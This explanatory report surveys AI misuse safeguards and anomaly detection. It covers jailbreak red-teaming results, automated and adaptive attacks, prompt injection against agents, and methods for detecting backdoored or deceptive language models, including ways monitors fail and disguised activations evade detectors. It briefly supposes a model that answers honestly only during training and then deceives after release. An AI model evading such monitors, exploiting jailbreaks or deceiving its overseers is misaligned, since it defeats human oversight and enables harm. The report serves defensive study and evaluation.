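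OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favor the newer model. OpenAI notes that its fixed jailbreak set consists of prompts designed to beat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. A 91.5% refusal rate would also be poor protection by itself against anyone willing to try a dozen times. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that read text and activations, and applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers risky. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls it an open question whether training a model to behave well can be made reliably robust.

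### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues tested, show how much protection a filter outside the model can add. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

To make training data, a model without refusal training generates requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model generates new attacks. The classifiers learn what to let through from harmless conversations collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data.

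The finished system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. The second rescores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for succeeding. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the graders required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. One apparent success came from a software bug that let through up to 128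 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output.

This prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated jailbreaks of kinds absent from its training data. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

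So people spent thousands of hours on a version that nobody could deploy, while the deployable version faced only automated attacks. That leaves a real gap in the evidence. A comparison on a sample of the participants' prompts does suggest where the protection came from:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
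| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because so many participants had altered the questions. Even so, protection against people who were trying hard came largely from the classifiers, with little from refusal training.

Sharma and colleagues also give an illustrative model of an attacker who must complete many steps in a row. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If every step of a ten-step process needed such an answer, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The model understates the attacker's chances, because a real attacker can look up a missing step elsewhere or keep asking.

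### A cheaper successor that starts with a probe

Anthropic's original system judged requests and answers separately, which let attackers find exchanges in which neither looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed this and then reduced the computing required. Testers had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

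| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

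The last system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, begins with a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe uses every layer and updates its score with each token. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also gave more weight in the training loss to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, because the early part of a harmful exchange may be harmless. About 5.5% of traffic scored high enough to be sent to a separate classifier, and the final decision weighted the two scores almost equally.

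The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small, separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. If the earlier system's overhead was close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

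Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less than those of two classifiers did, so one could more often catch what the other missed. This is the expected advantage of layering different kinds of safeguards, and it is a practical use of activations that doesn't require understanding the model.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets all eight answers at half detail or better. Testers had found four universal jailbreaks in the system with separate classifiers, after 27 hours of work on average.

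The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. If the final system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The fall in wrongly refused requests from 0.38% to 0.05% comes from comparing two studies. Within the newer study, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%.

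Some attackers are stronger than paid volunteers. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system that uses both a small and a larger classifier, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A jailbreak that gets past the filters may still leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions, of which it normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two of the jailbreaks that beat the older classifiers, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Since the loss varied between jailbreaks, attackers may be able to find others that reduce accuracy less.

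### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a safeguard by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new attack for the later one, roughly 40 times the effort.

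The time an expert needed to find a jailbreak rose fortyfold in half a year, which is substantial, but 7 hours is still only one working day for one person. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. It expects that a novice would take far longer, but a novice can copy a working jailbreak once an expert shares it. Protection then depends on how quickly the company notices the jailbreak and blocks it.

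Progress has also been uneven. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended categories, and AISI often found safeguards against other harmful requests much easier to get past. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (its group of attack testers), the time needed to jailbreak a model ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the provider. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

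In 2026, AISI still needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of the system card that OpenAI published in July. AISI's testers had far more access to the system than ordinary users get, so outsiders would probably need at least as long.

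### The price of a jailbreak

Expert hours are hard to compare between models because experts differ and learn as they go. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, instead ran the same automated attacks on four models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker would have to spend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by experts.

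| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound because the search found nothing, and there may be nothing of this kind to find.

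GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the model family in which AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and AISI had more access and expertise. AISI also tested pre-launch versions, whose weaknesses OpenAI may have fixed by July. A score of zero therefore means that a model withstands low-cost attacks assembled from public material. Timm and colleagues likewise call their standard a minimum that does not guarantee security.

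The low prices are the more worrying part of the table because someone blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model. The weakest capable model therefore largely determines how well the public is protected. Timm and colleagues argue that Grok and Gemini could close most of this gap with publicly described methods that other developers already use.

### Repeated and adaptive attacks

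An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99^100). Cutting the chance per try to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports, for example, that after an AI system refused a dangerous request from testers at AISI, they had a program send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave a detailed answer.

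OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests by giving attackers n attempts and counting a model as successful only if it withstands all of them. The attackers can adjust their approach after each reply. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure, against attackers quite unlike those in its training.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. In October 2025, researchers showed that published defences did far worse once attackers adapted to them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same contrast in these two newer models, using 7,826 harmful aims. The models withstood most attacks and stopped nearly all that used fixed disguises. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' replies.

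Defenders reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined expert can beat it, because it makes attacks harder, which deters some people, and because failed attempts can expose the attacker. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of leading the company to close the account. The chance of succeeding before the account is closed is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many tries the attacker plans. Someone who can open six accounts has a chance of about 67%, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open another account under a new name.

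Such safeguards can inconvenience honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long agent tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

### Agents that read hostile text

Prompt injection weakens the argument from detection because the attacker may not have an account with the AI company. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can wait for agents to read it, and each agent that does gives the attacker another try.

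OpenAI reports that resistance to injected instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, averaged over its internal tests. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, by a factor of about 18. If real attacks succeeded equally often and 1,000 agents visited a malicious page, it would still take over about two of them. Real attacks could succeed more often because these tests use GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that OpenAI trains against.

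A different approach limits what an attacker can do by fooling the model. One design uses two copies of a model, a planner and a reader. The planner receives only the user's request, such as "find the total on this invoice and email it to my accountant", and writes the steps. The reader opens the invoice but has no tools and can return only a number. Ordinary software then emails that number to an address the planner set before the reader opened the invoice. Hidden instructions in the invoice can still make the reader report a false total, but they cannot redirect the email or send other files.

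This protection comes from the program around the model, so it holds however persuasive the hidden text is. But it also limits what the agent can do. If a user says "deal with whatever this email asks for", the right steps depend on the untrusted text, so the planner cannot write them in advance. Many of the jobs people want agents to do are like this.

AISI and the security company Gray Swan held the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition that let large numbers of outsiders attack agents. From the entries, the organisers selected attacks for a range of malicious requests and ran them against many models. Scores on a hard science test, which AISI used as a measure of capability, explained less than 10% of the variation in the models' robustness (R² = 0.097). A company therefore cannot expect the problem to disappear as its models become more capable. AISI notes that a more capable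 model may even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language that its monitor doesn't. Because the organisers reused a fixed set of attacks, the comparison shows little about how the models would fare against attackers who adapt.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences depend on a company controlling access to the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the classifiers and has no account that the company could close. AISI reports that basic techniques also cheaply remove trained refusals. The developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that people already have.

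The remaining option is to make the model itself less able to do harm. Developers can use keywords or a classifier to find documents about, say, weapons development and remove them from the training data before pretraining. The model then can't supply the answer even if a user tampers with its refusals. AISI mentions early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning some harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.

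The Frontier Model Forum describes three limits of filtering training data. Much of the dangerous material is also useful, so removing all of it would badly weaken a model for medicine or computer security. A model may also piece together a dangerous method from documents that are individually harmless. And a user can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or pasting the information into the prompt. Filtering therefore seems best suited to dangers that depend on specialised facts that are hard to obtain. It is less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

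Developers can also try unlearning, which aims to remove an ability from a model after it is trained. A test of tamper resistance measures how much further training it takes to restore the ability. According to the Forum, a small dataset and modest effort may be enough, and the model may infer some of the missing knowledge from related facts it still has.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this into account in its case for strong safeguards on closed models. It expects that abilities now confined to the best models will become cheap and widespread, and it values safeguards because they delay this. The delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", lets defenders use the new abilities to fix weaknesses before attackers have them. For cyber skills, the delay is short. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released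 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Even a perfect filter on the best closed models would therefore give defenders only about half a year, unless the developers of open models also find a way to restrict these abilities.

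## Tests of anomaly detection

The safeguard classifiers in the attack tests learned from examples of the harm they block, so someone had to foresee that harm. An anomaly detector needs only ordinary cases for training, but an alarm means only that a case is unusual, and a person or another system still has to work out whether it is harmful.

### Four places to look

A company can look for anomalies in a model's inputs. A prompt that is mostly encoded text, for example, differs from nearly everything ordinary users send. Checking inputs takes little compute, but a backdoor's trigger may be a single common word, in which case the input looks normal.

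Two inputs that look alike may still produce different activations, because a trigger has to change the model's computation to change its answer. Reading the activations requires white-box access.

The company can examine an agent's sequence of actions. The detector has to assess each action in context, because opening a file of passwords is routine when the agent is setting up a server but strange when it is correcting spelling.

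Some misuse is visible only when activity is compared across accounts. For example, forty new accounts might each ask for a small piece of the same program, with nothing odd about any single request.

### Three anomaly scores

A simple anomaly score measures low confidence as one minus the probability a classifier gives its most likely label. With three possible labels, probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 give a score of 0.04, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.60. Hard but ordinary questions also score high, and some dangerous cases score low. For example, Microsoft found that a trigger tied to a fixed response makes a language model's output less random than usual, so the warning sign is unusually high confidence.

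Reconstruction error is measured with an autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild normal cases. Suppose that normal activations consist of two numbers, the second always twice the first, and that the autoencoder keeps only the position along that line. It rebuilds (2, 4) perfectly. It rebuilds (4, −2) as (0, 0), a squared error of 4² + 2² = 20. But it also rebuilds (20, 40) perfectly, even if no normal case is nearly that large.

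The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an activation h lies from the average, allowing for how much normal activations vary in each direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation on trusted examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose that the average is (0, 0) and that the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the average, but D is 2 for the first point (D² = 16/4) and 4 for the second (D² = 16/1). The second point is more anomalous because normal cases are rarely that far from the average in that direction.

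The distance becomes less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows. If an activation's 4,096 numbers follow a normal distribution, D² averages 4,096 on ordinary cases, with a standard deviation of about 90. A backdoor that shifts the activation by ten standard deviations in one direction adds about 100 to D², which is easy to miss among that variation.

### From a score to an alarm

To choose a threshold, the company decides what false positive rate it can tolerate and scores trusted cases that it did not use to build the detector. With 1,000 cases and a tolerable rate of 1%, it sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. In the two-number example, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of ordinary cases beyond a distance D is e^(−D²/2), so a 1% rate gives a threshold of about D = 3.03. The detector flags (0, 4) but not (4, 0), because 13.5% of ordinary cases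 lie farther out than (4, 0).

Published tests often use few examples known to be clean. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes setting a detection threshold on 50 clean prompts for a 5% false positive rate and checking it on 50 more. Fifty prompts are enough for a rough check at 5%, but too few to show whether a detector meets the far lower rates that a company with millions of users needs.

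Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many anomalies at a low false positive rate. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1%, and only about 22% at 0.1%.

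### The right answer for the wrong reason

An unusual input does not always lead to unusual processing, and an ordinary-looking input sometimes does. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, proposed looking for outliers in how a model handles an input. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

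In the post's main example, cameras film a diamond in a vault and a model predicts what they will show. In the trusted examples, the diamond stays on camera because nobody has moved it. A robber could produce the same picture by swapping in a fake between two frames or by tampering with the cameras. The model's prediction that a diamond will appear on camera would still be correct, but for a different reason, and anyone who read only the prediction would think the diamond was safe.

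The Center plans to find an explanation, based on the model's weights, of why the model predicts a steady picture on the trusted examples. For each new input, the monitor then checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. This check can detect a new mechanism without anyone having to understand it. For example, if some measure of the output is 5 points above its average and the usual causes account for only 1 of them, the other 4 points need a different explanation.

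The Alignment Research Center hoped that anomaly detection would expose a model that answers honestly in training only to survive, then gives false answers after release. The model would use the same knowledge of the world for both kinds of answer, but in training it would always decide to be honest. The Center admitted that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find the explanations this method needs.

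It suggested backdoors as a test case, because researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly which inputs trigger it. It also predicted that recognising a triggering input when it arrives would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested anomaly detection on what it calls quirky models. It trained these language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when the prompt mentioned Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone does not show which method the model used. EleutherAI trained the detectors on Alice's questions, then tested whether they could pick out Bob's.

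In the original experiment, the average AUROC was 0.95, but a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. The researchers therefore made up 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many detectors on two open models. These included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an activation and around its neighbours. Other detectors counted sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted examples, or estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the model were disabled. The table gives the average AUROC across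 detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Comparing city populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On Llama, the detectors did well on arithmetic and were close to chance on the other tasks. For some of these, this may be because Llama had not properly learned to treat Bob differently, but it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment. The population test also involved an extreme change between the easy and hard questions, because Alice's correct answer was always "true" on the easy ones and never on the hard ones. Detectors on Mistral still worked despite the same change.

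Among detectors that used only trusted examples, the best averaged an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Under the bell-curve assumption, the Llama score corresponds to catching about 9% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate. Llama was the more capable model, but two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve.

Using several of these detectors together would add little protection. Across tasks and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the autoencoder count. The methods that estimated the effect of disabling parts of the model were more independent (a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison), but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

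EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because they suggested that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

### Detecting a mechanism by disturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they record the model's loss on some trusted examples and on the answer it originally gave to a new input. If that answer depends on the same mechanism as the trusted examples, these losses tend to rise and fall together, so the method flags the input as anomalous when their correlation is low.

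The method should work especially well on backdoors. To pass ordinary tests, a backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact, so it has to rely mainly on combinations of weights that hardly affect those answers. The same small changes to the weights then affect the triggered answer differently from the trusted ones.

| Backdoor in a language model | Mahalanobis distance | Best other method based on activations | Disturbing the weights |
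|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase sets it off | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| It depends on the user's job, which the model infers from a biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| The model's training disguised its activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs come from small tests of artificial behaviour, in which the backdoor always produced the same hostile sentence. The largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters. Under the bell-curve assumption, even an AUROC of 0.982 means catching about 74% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate and 45% at 0.1%. The method also needs much more compute than reading activations, because it runs the model many times with altered weights. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using an activation monitor that needs less compute, with a low threshold, and then using their method to check what the monitor flags.

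In their tests on image models, detection worked less well when fewer training examples were doctored. On their scale, a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When 5% of the training data were doctored, their best method for judging images one at a time scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

### Scanning a whole model for backdoors

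A company that downloads a model or pays someone else to adapt one would like to find any backdoor before using the model. The US government's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 under the intelligence research agency IARPA, had teams build detectors and tested them on models the teams had not seen. Some detectors searched the weights for statistical oddities, while others used trigger inversion, a search for an input that would set off hidden behaviour.

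*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) says that weight analysis became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach but needed a lot of compute. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. When the programme's evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. Such triggers may still be useful to an attacker who can try them repeatedly. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made much less difference, with a median fall in AUROC of under 0.05.

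Some false alarms came from flaws that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. An alarm about a natural trojan is not evidence of sabotage, but it may still be worth acting on.

Microsoft announced a scanner that detects backdoors in open-weight language models without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models: they attend to the trigger largely regardless of the rest of the prompt, they reproduce fragments of the poisoned training data, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion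 parameters and says the false positive rate was low but gives no figure.

The scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Triggers that consist of an idea rather than a phrase may be even harder for it to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test measured whether the model would leak its trigger and did not include the scanner's ranking steps.

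Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, reports detection rates and a measured false positive rate. A script subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of the adapted version and lists the words that the change affects most. A language model reads this one-page list and a description of what the adaptation is supposed to do, then looks for anything relevant to security that the description does not cover. The main backdoor made a coding model send web requests to a different address.

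The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). If one adapted model in a thousand contained such a backdoor, about 4% of the flagged models would have one. The method found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, small sets of added weights that many developers train instead of changing the whole model. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

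A simpler check did at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the adapted model on six example tasks and gave the reader a list of the words the adapted model had become more likely to write. With this list, the reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The difference on the 47 models could be due to chance, but the difference on the adapters is large. Inspecting weights does not require guessing the trigger, but it had no clear advantage over running the model in these tests.

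All these tests used models far smaller than frontier models. The main experiments in Bulut's study used a model with 270 million parameters. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports testing a detector for triggering prompts with 75 adapters for models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. According to Reese and colleagues, the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all include models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents.

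### Agents and accounts

Dorothy Denning proposed anomaly detection in 1986 as a way to detect intruders in computer systems. Similar monitoring could be applied to AI agents, but there is very little published evidence on how well it works for frontier models. Detection rates at a stated false positive rate are especially hard to find. The companies that run these models have the logs needed to measure these rates.

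A detector can estimate from ordinary runs how likely each action is, given the task and the actions before it. The surprise of an action with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. An action with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, of which 199 score 1 bit each and one scores 10. The average rises only from 1 to about 1.05 bits, so a detector that averages over the run will probably miss the unusual action. Anthropic's automated audit failed in a similar way when it averaged evidence of sabotage over thousands of conversations.

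Using the highest score in each run avoids this, but longer runs then cause more false alarms. If one harmless action in a thousand raises an alarm, about 18% of harmless 200-action runs will raise at least one (1 − 0.999^200). A threshold that works for short tasks may therefore cause too many false alarms on long ones.

To detect coordinated accounts, a company could count how many new accounts send nearly identical requests. Suppose the average is two per hour. If the accounts act independently, the chance of ten or more in one hour is about 1 in 20,000, so ten would be a strong anomaly. But a popular post could easily produce the same pattern, because people also copy prompts from each other.

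### Objections and replies

The popular post is one example of a general problem, which is that most new uses of a model are harmless. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, names relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour as a core problem for the approach. A model may use an unfamiliar mechanism because someone has triggered a backdoor or because someone has asked it to translate a language that rarely appears in its inputs, and the anomaly score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

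Defenders can reply that people can review the runs a detector flags before anyone acts on them. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs are dangerous and that reviewers have time to read 500. If they choose at random, they will find 0.05 dangerous runs on average. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 40% of dangerous runs at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags roughly 500 runs, of which about four are dangerous. More than 99% of the alarms are false, but reviewers who read them find 80 times as many dangerous runs as they would at random. This is a good argument for using anomaly detection to decide what people read, but a poor one for letting it block users automatically. The benefit also depends on reviewers recognising the dangerous runs they read.

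What counts as normal also changes with each new model and product. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a backdoor detector with no false alarms under one training recipe flagged 2 of 6 clean models in a run that varied the recipe. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

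The researchers could make that repair because they knew what had changed and which models were clean. A company that updates its product every week would have to keep collecting trusted examples and resetting the threshold. If it updates the baseline automatically from recent traffic, slowly spreading misuse can become part of that baseline.

A fault present from the start is harder to detect because it is part of the baseline. Keenan and colleagues say that users of their method have to trust the mechanisms behind the reference examples as well as the answers. The method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. But if a model has pursued a hidden goal in every example, there are no clean examples to compare with.

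Comparing a model with an earlier version, as Bulut does, can help if the fault arose between the two versions. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a dishonest model will at least have to change how it makes decisions when it stops behaving well. That change might be detectable even if the model's motives were wrong all along, but none of these experiments has tested this on a model that developed such motives without researchers planting them.

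A capable adversary may also try to make its activations look normal. In the experiment with disguised activations, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.660. The new method, which disturbs the weights, still scored perfectly, but the disguise targeted detectors that use activations. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the new method, so the results do not show how it would perform against an attack designed for it.

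Having to look normal can limit what an adversary can do. An agent that has to keep to its usual files and machines, for example, may be unable to steal data from anywhere else. The Alignment Research Center makes a stronger version of this argument using the example of a diamond in a vault. If the diamond stays on camera for exactly the normal reason, it is still in the vault. This argument works only if the monitor can check the full explanation, including whether the cameras are recording the real diamond. A detector that compares activations or lists of actions checks much less, which gives an adversary more ways to do harm while appearing normal.

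## Use of the three on deployed models

Developers of frontier models already filter requests, read activations and monitor how people and agents use their models. How they can respond to a problem depends on the method that detects it. A filter can stop an answer before the user sees it, while a monitor that reads agent runs after they finish can only alert someone. Findings from a pre-release audit go to the people deciding on the release, who weigh them against other evidence.

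| Practice | Disclosed by | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifiers on public models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Block a request or an answer |
| Activation probes for misuse | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Pick out suspicious exchanges, usually for a second check |
| Reading activations in an audit | Anthropic | Inform the release decision |
| Alignment review before wide internal use | Anthropic | Inform the decision to let staff use the model as an agent |
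| Monitoring of finished agent runs | Anthropic | Alert staff |
| Sandboxes and classifiers around internal agents | Anthropic | Block an action |

### Filters and the terms of release

Filters have the most visible effect on who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

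The safeguards also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, so the classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. They raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported a wider margin, this time calling it temporary.

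Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity in either model. Widening the margin is a reasonable response to doubts about a filter, but it also suggests that Anthropic did not yet trust these classifiers at its preferred setting.

### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind uses activation probes to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. In January 2026, its researchers described how they developed the probes, using requests for help with cyberattacks as the test case. Their main difficulty was that probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones.

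Part of the cause is the same as for anomaly scores on long agent runs. Averaging scores over all tokens hides a 50-token harmful request among 100,000 tokens of code, while taking the highest score causes more false alarms as inputs get longer. Google DeepMind's MultiMax probe has several parts that can each learn to respond to a different sign of misuse. It takes the highest score from each part and adds them, so a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe used one overall maximum.

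The obvious alternative, training on long inputs, takes a lot of memory. If one layer of a model produces 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, its activations on a single 100,000-token input take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

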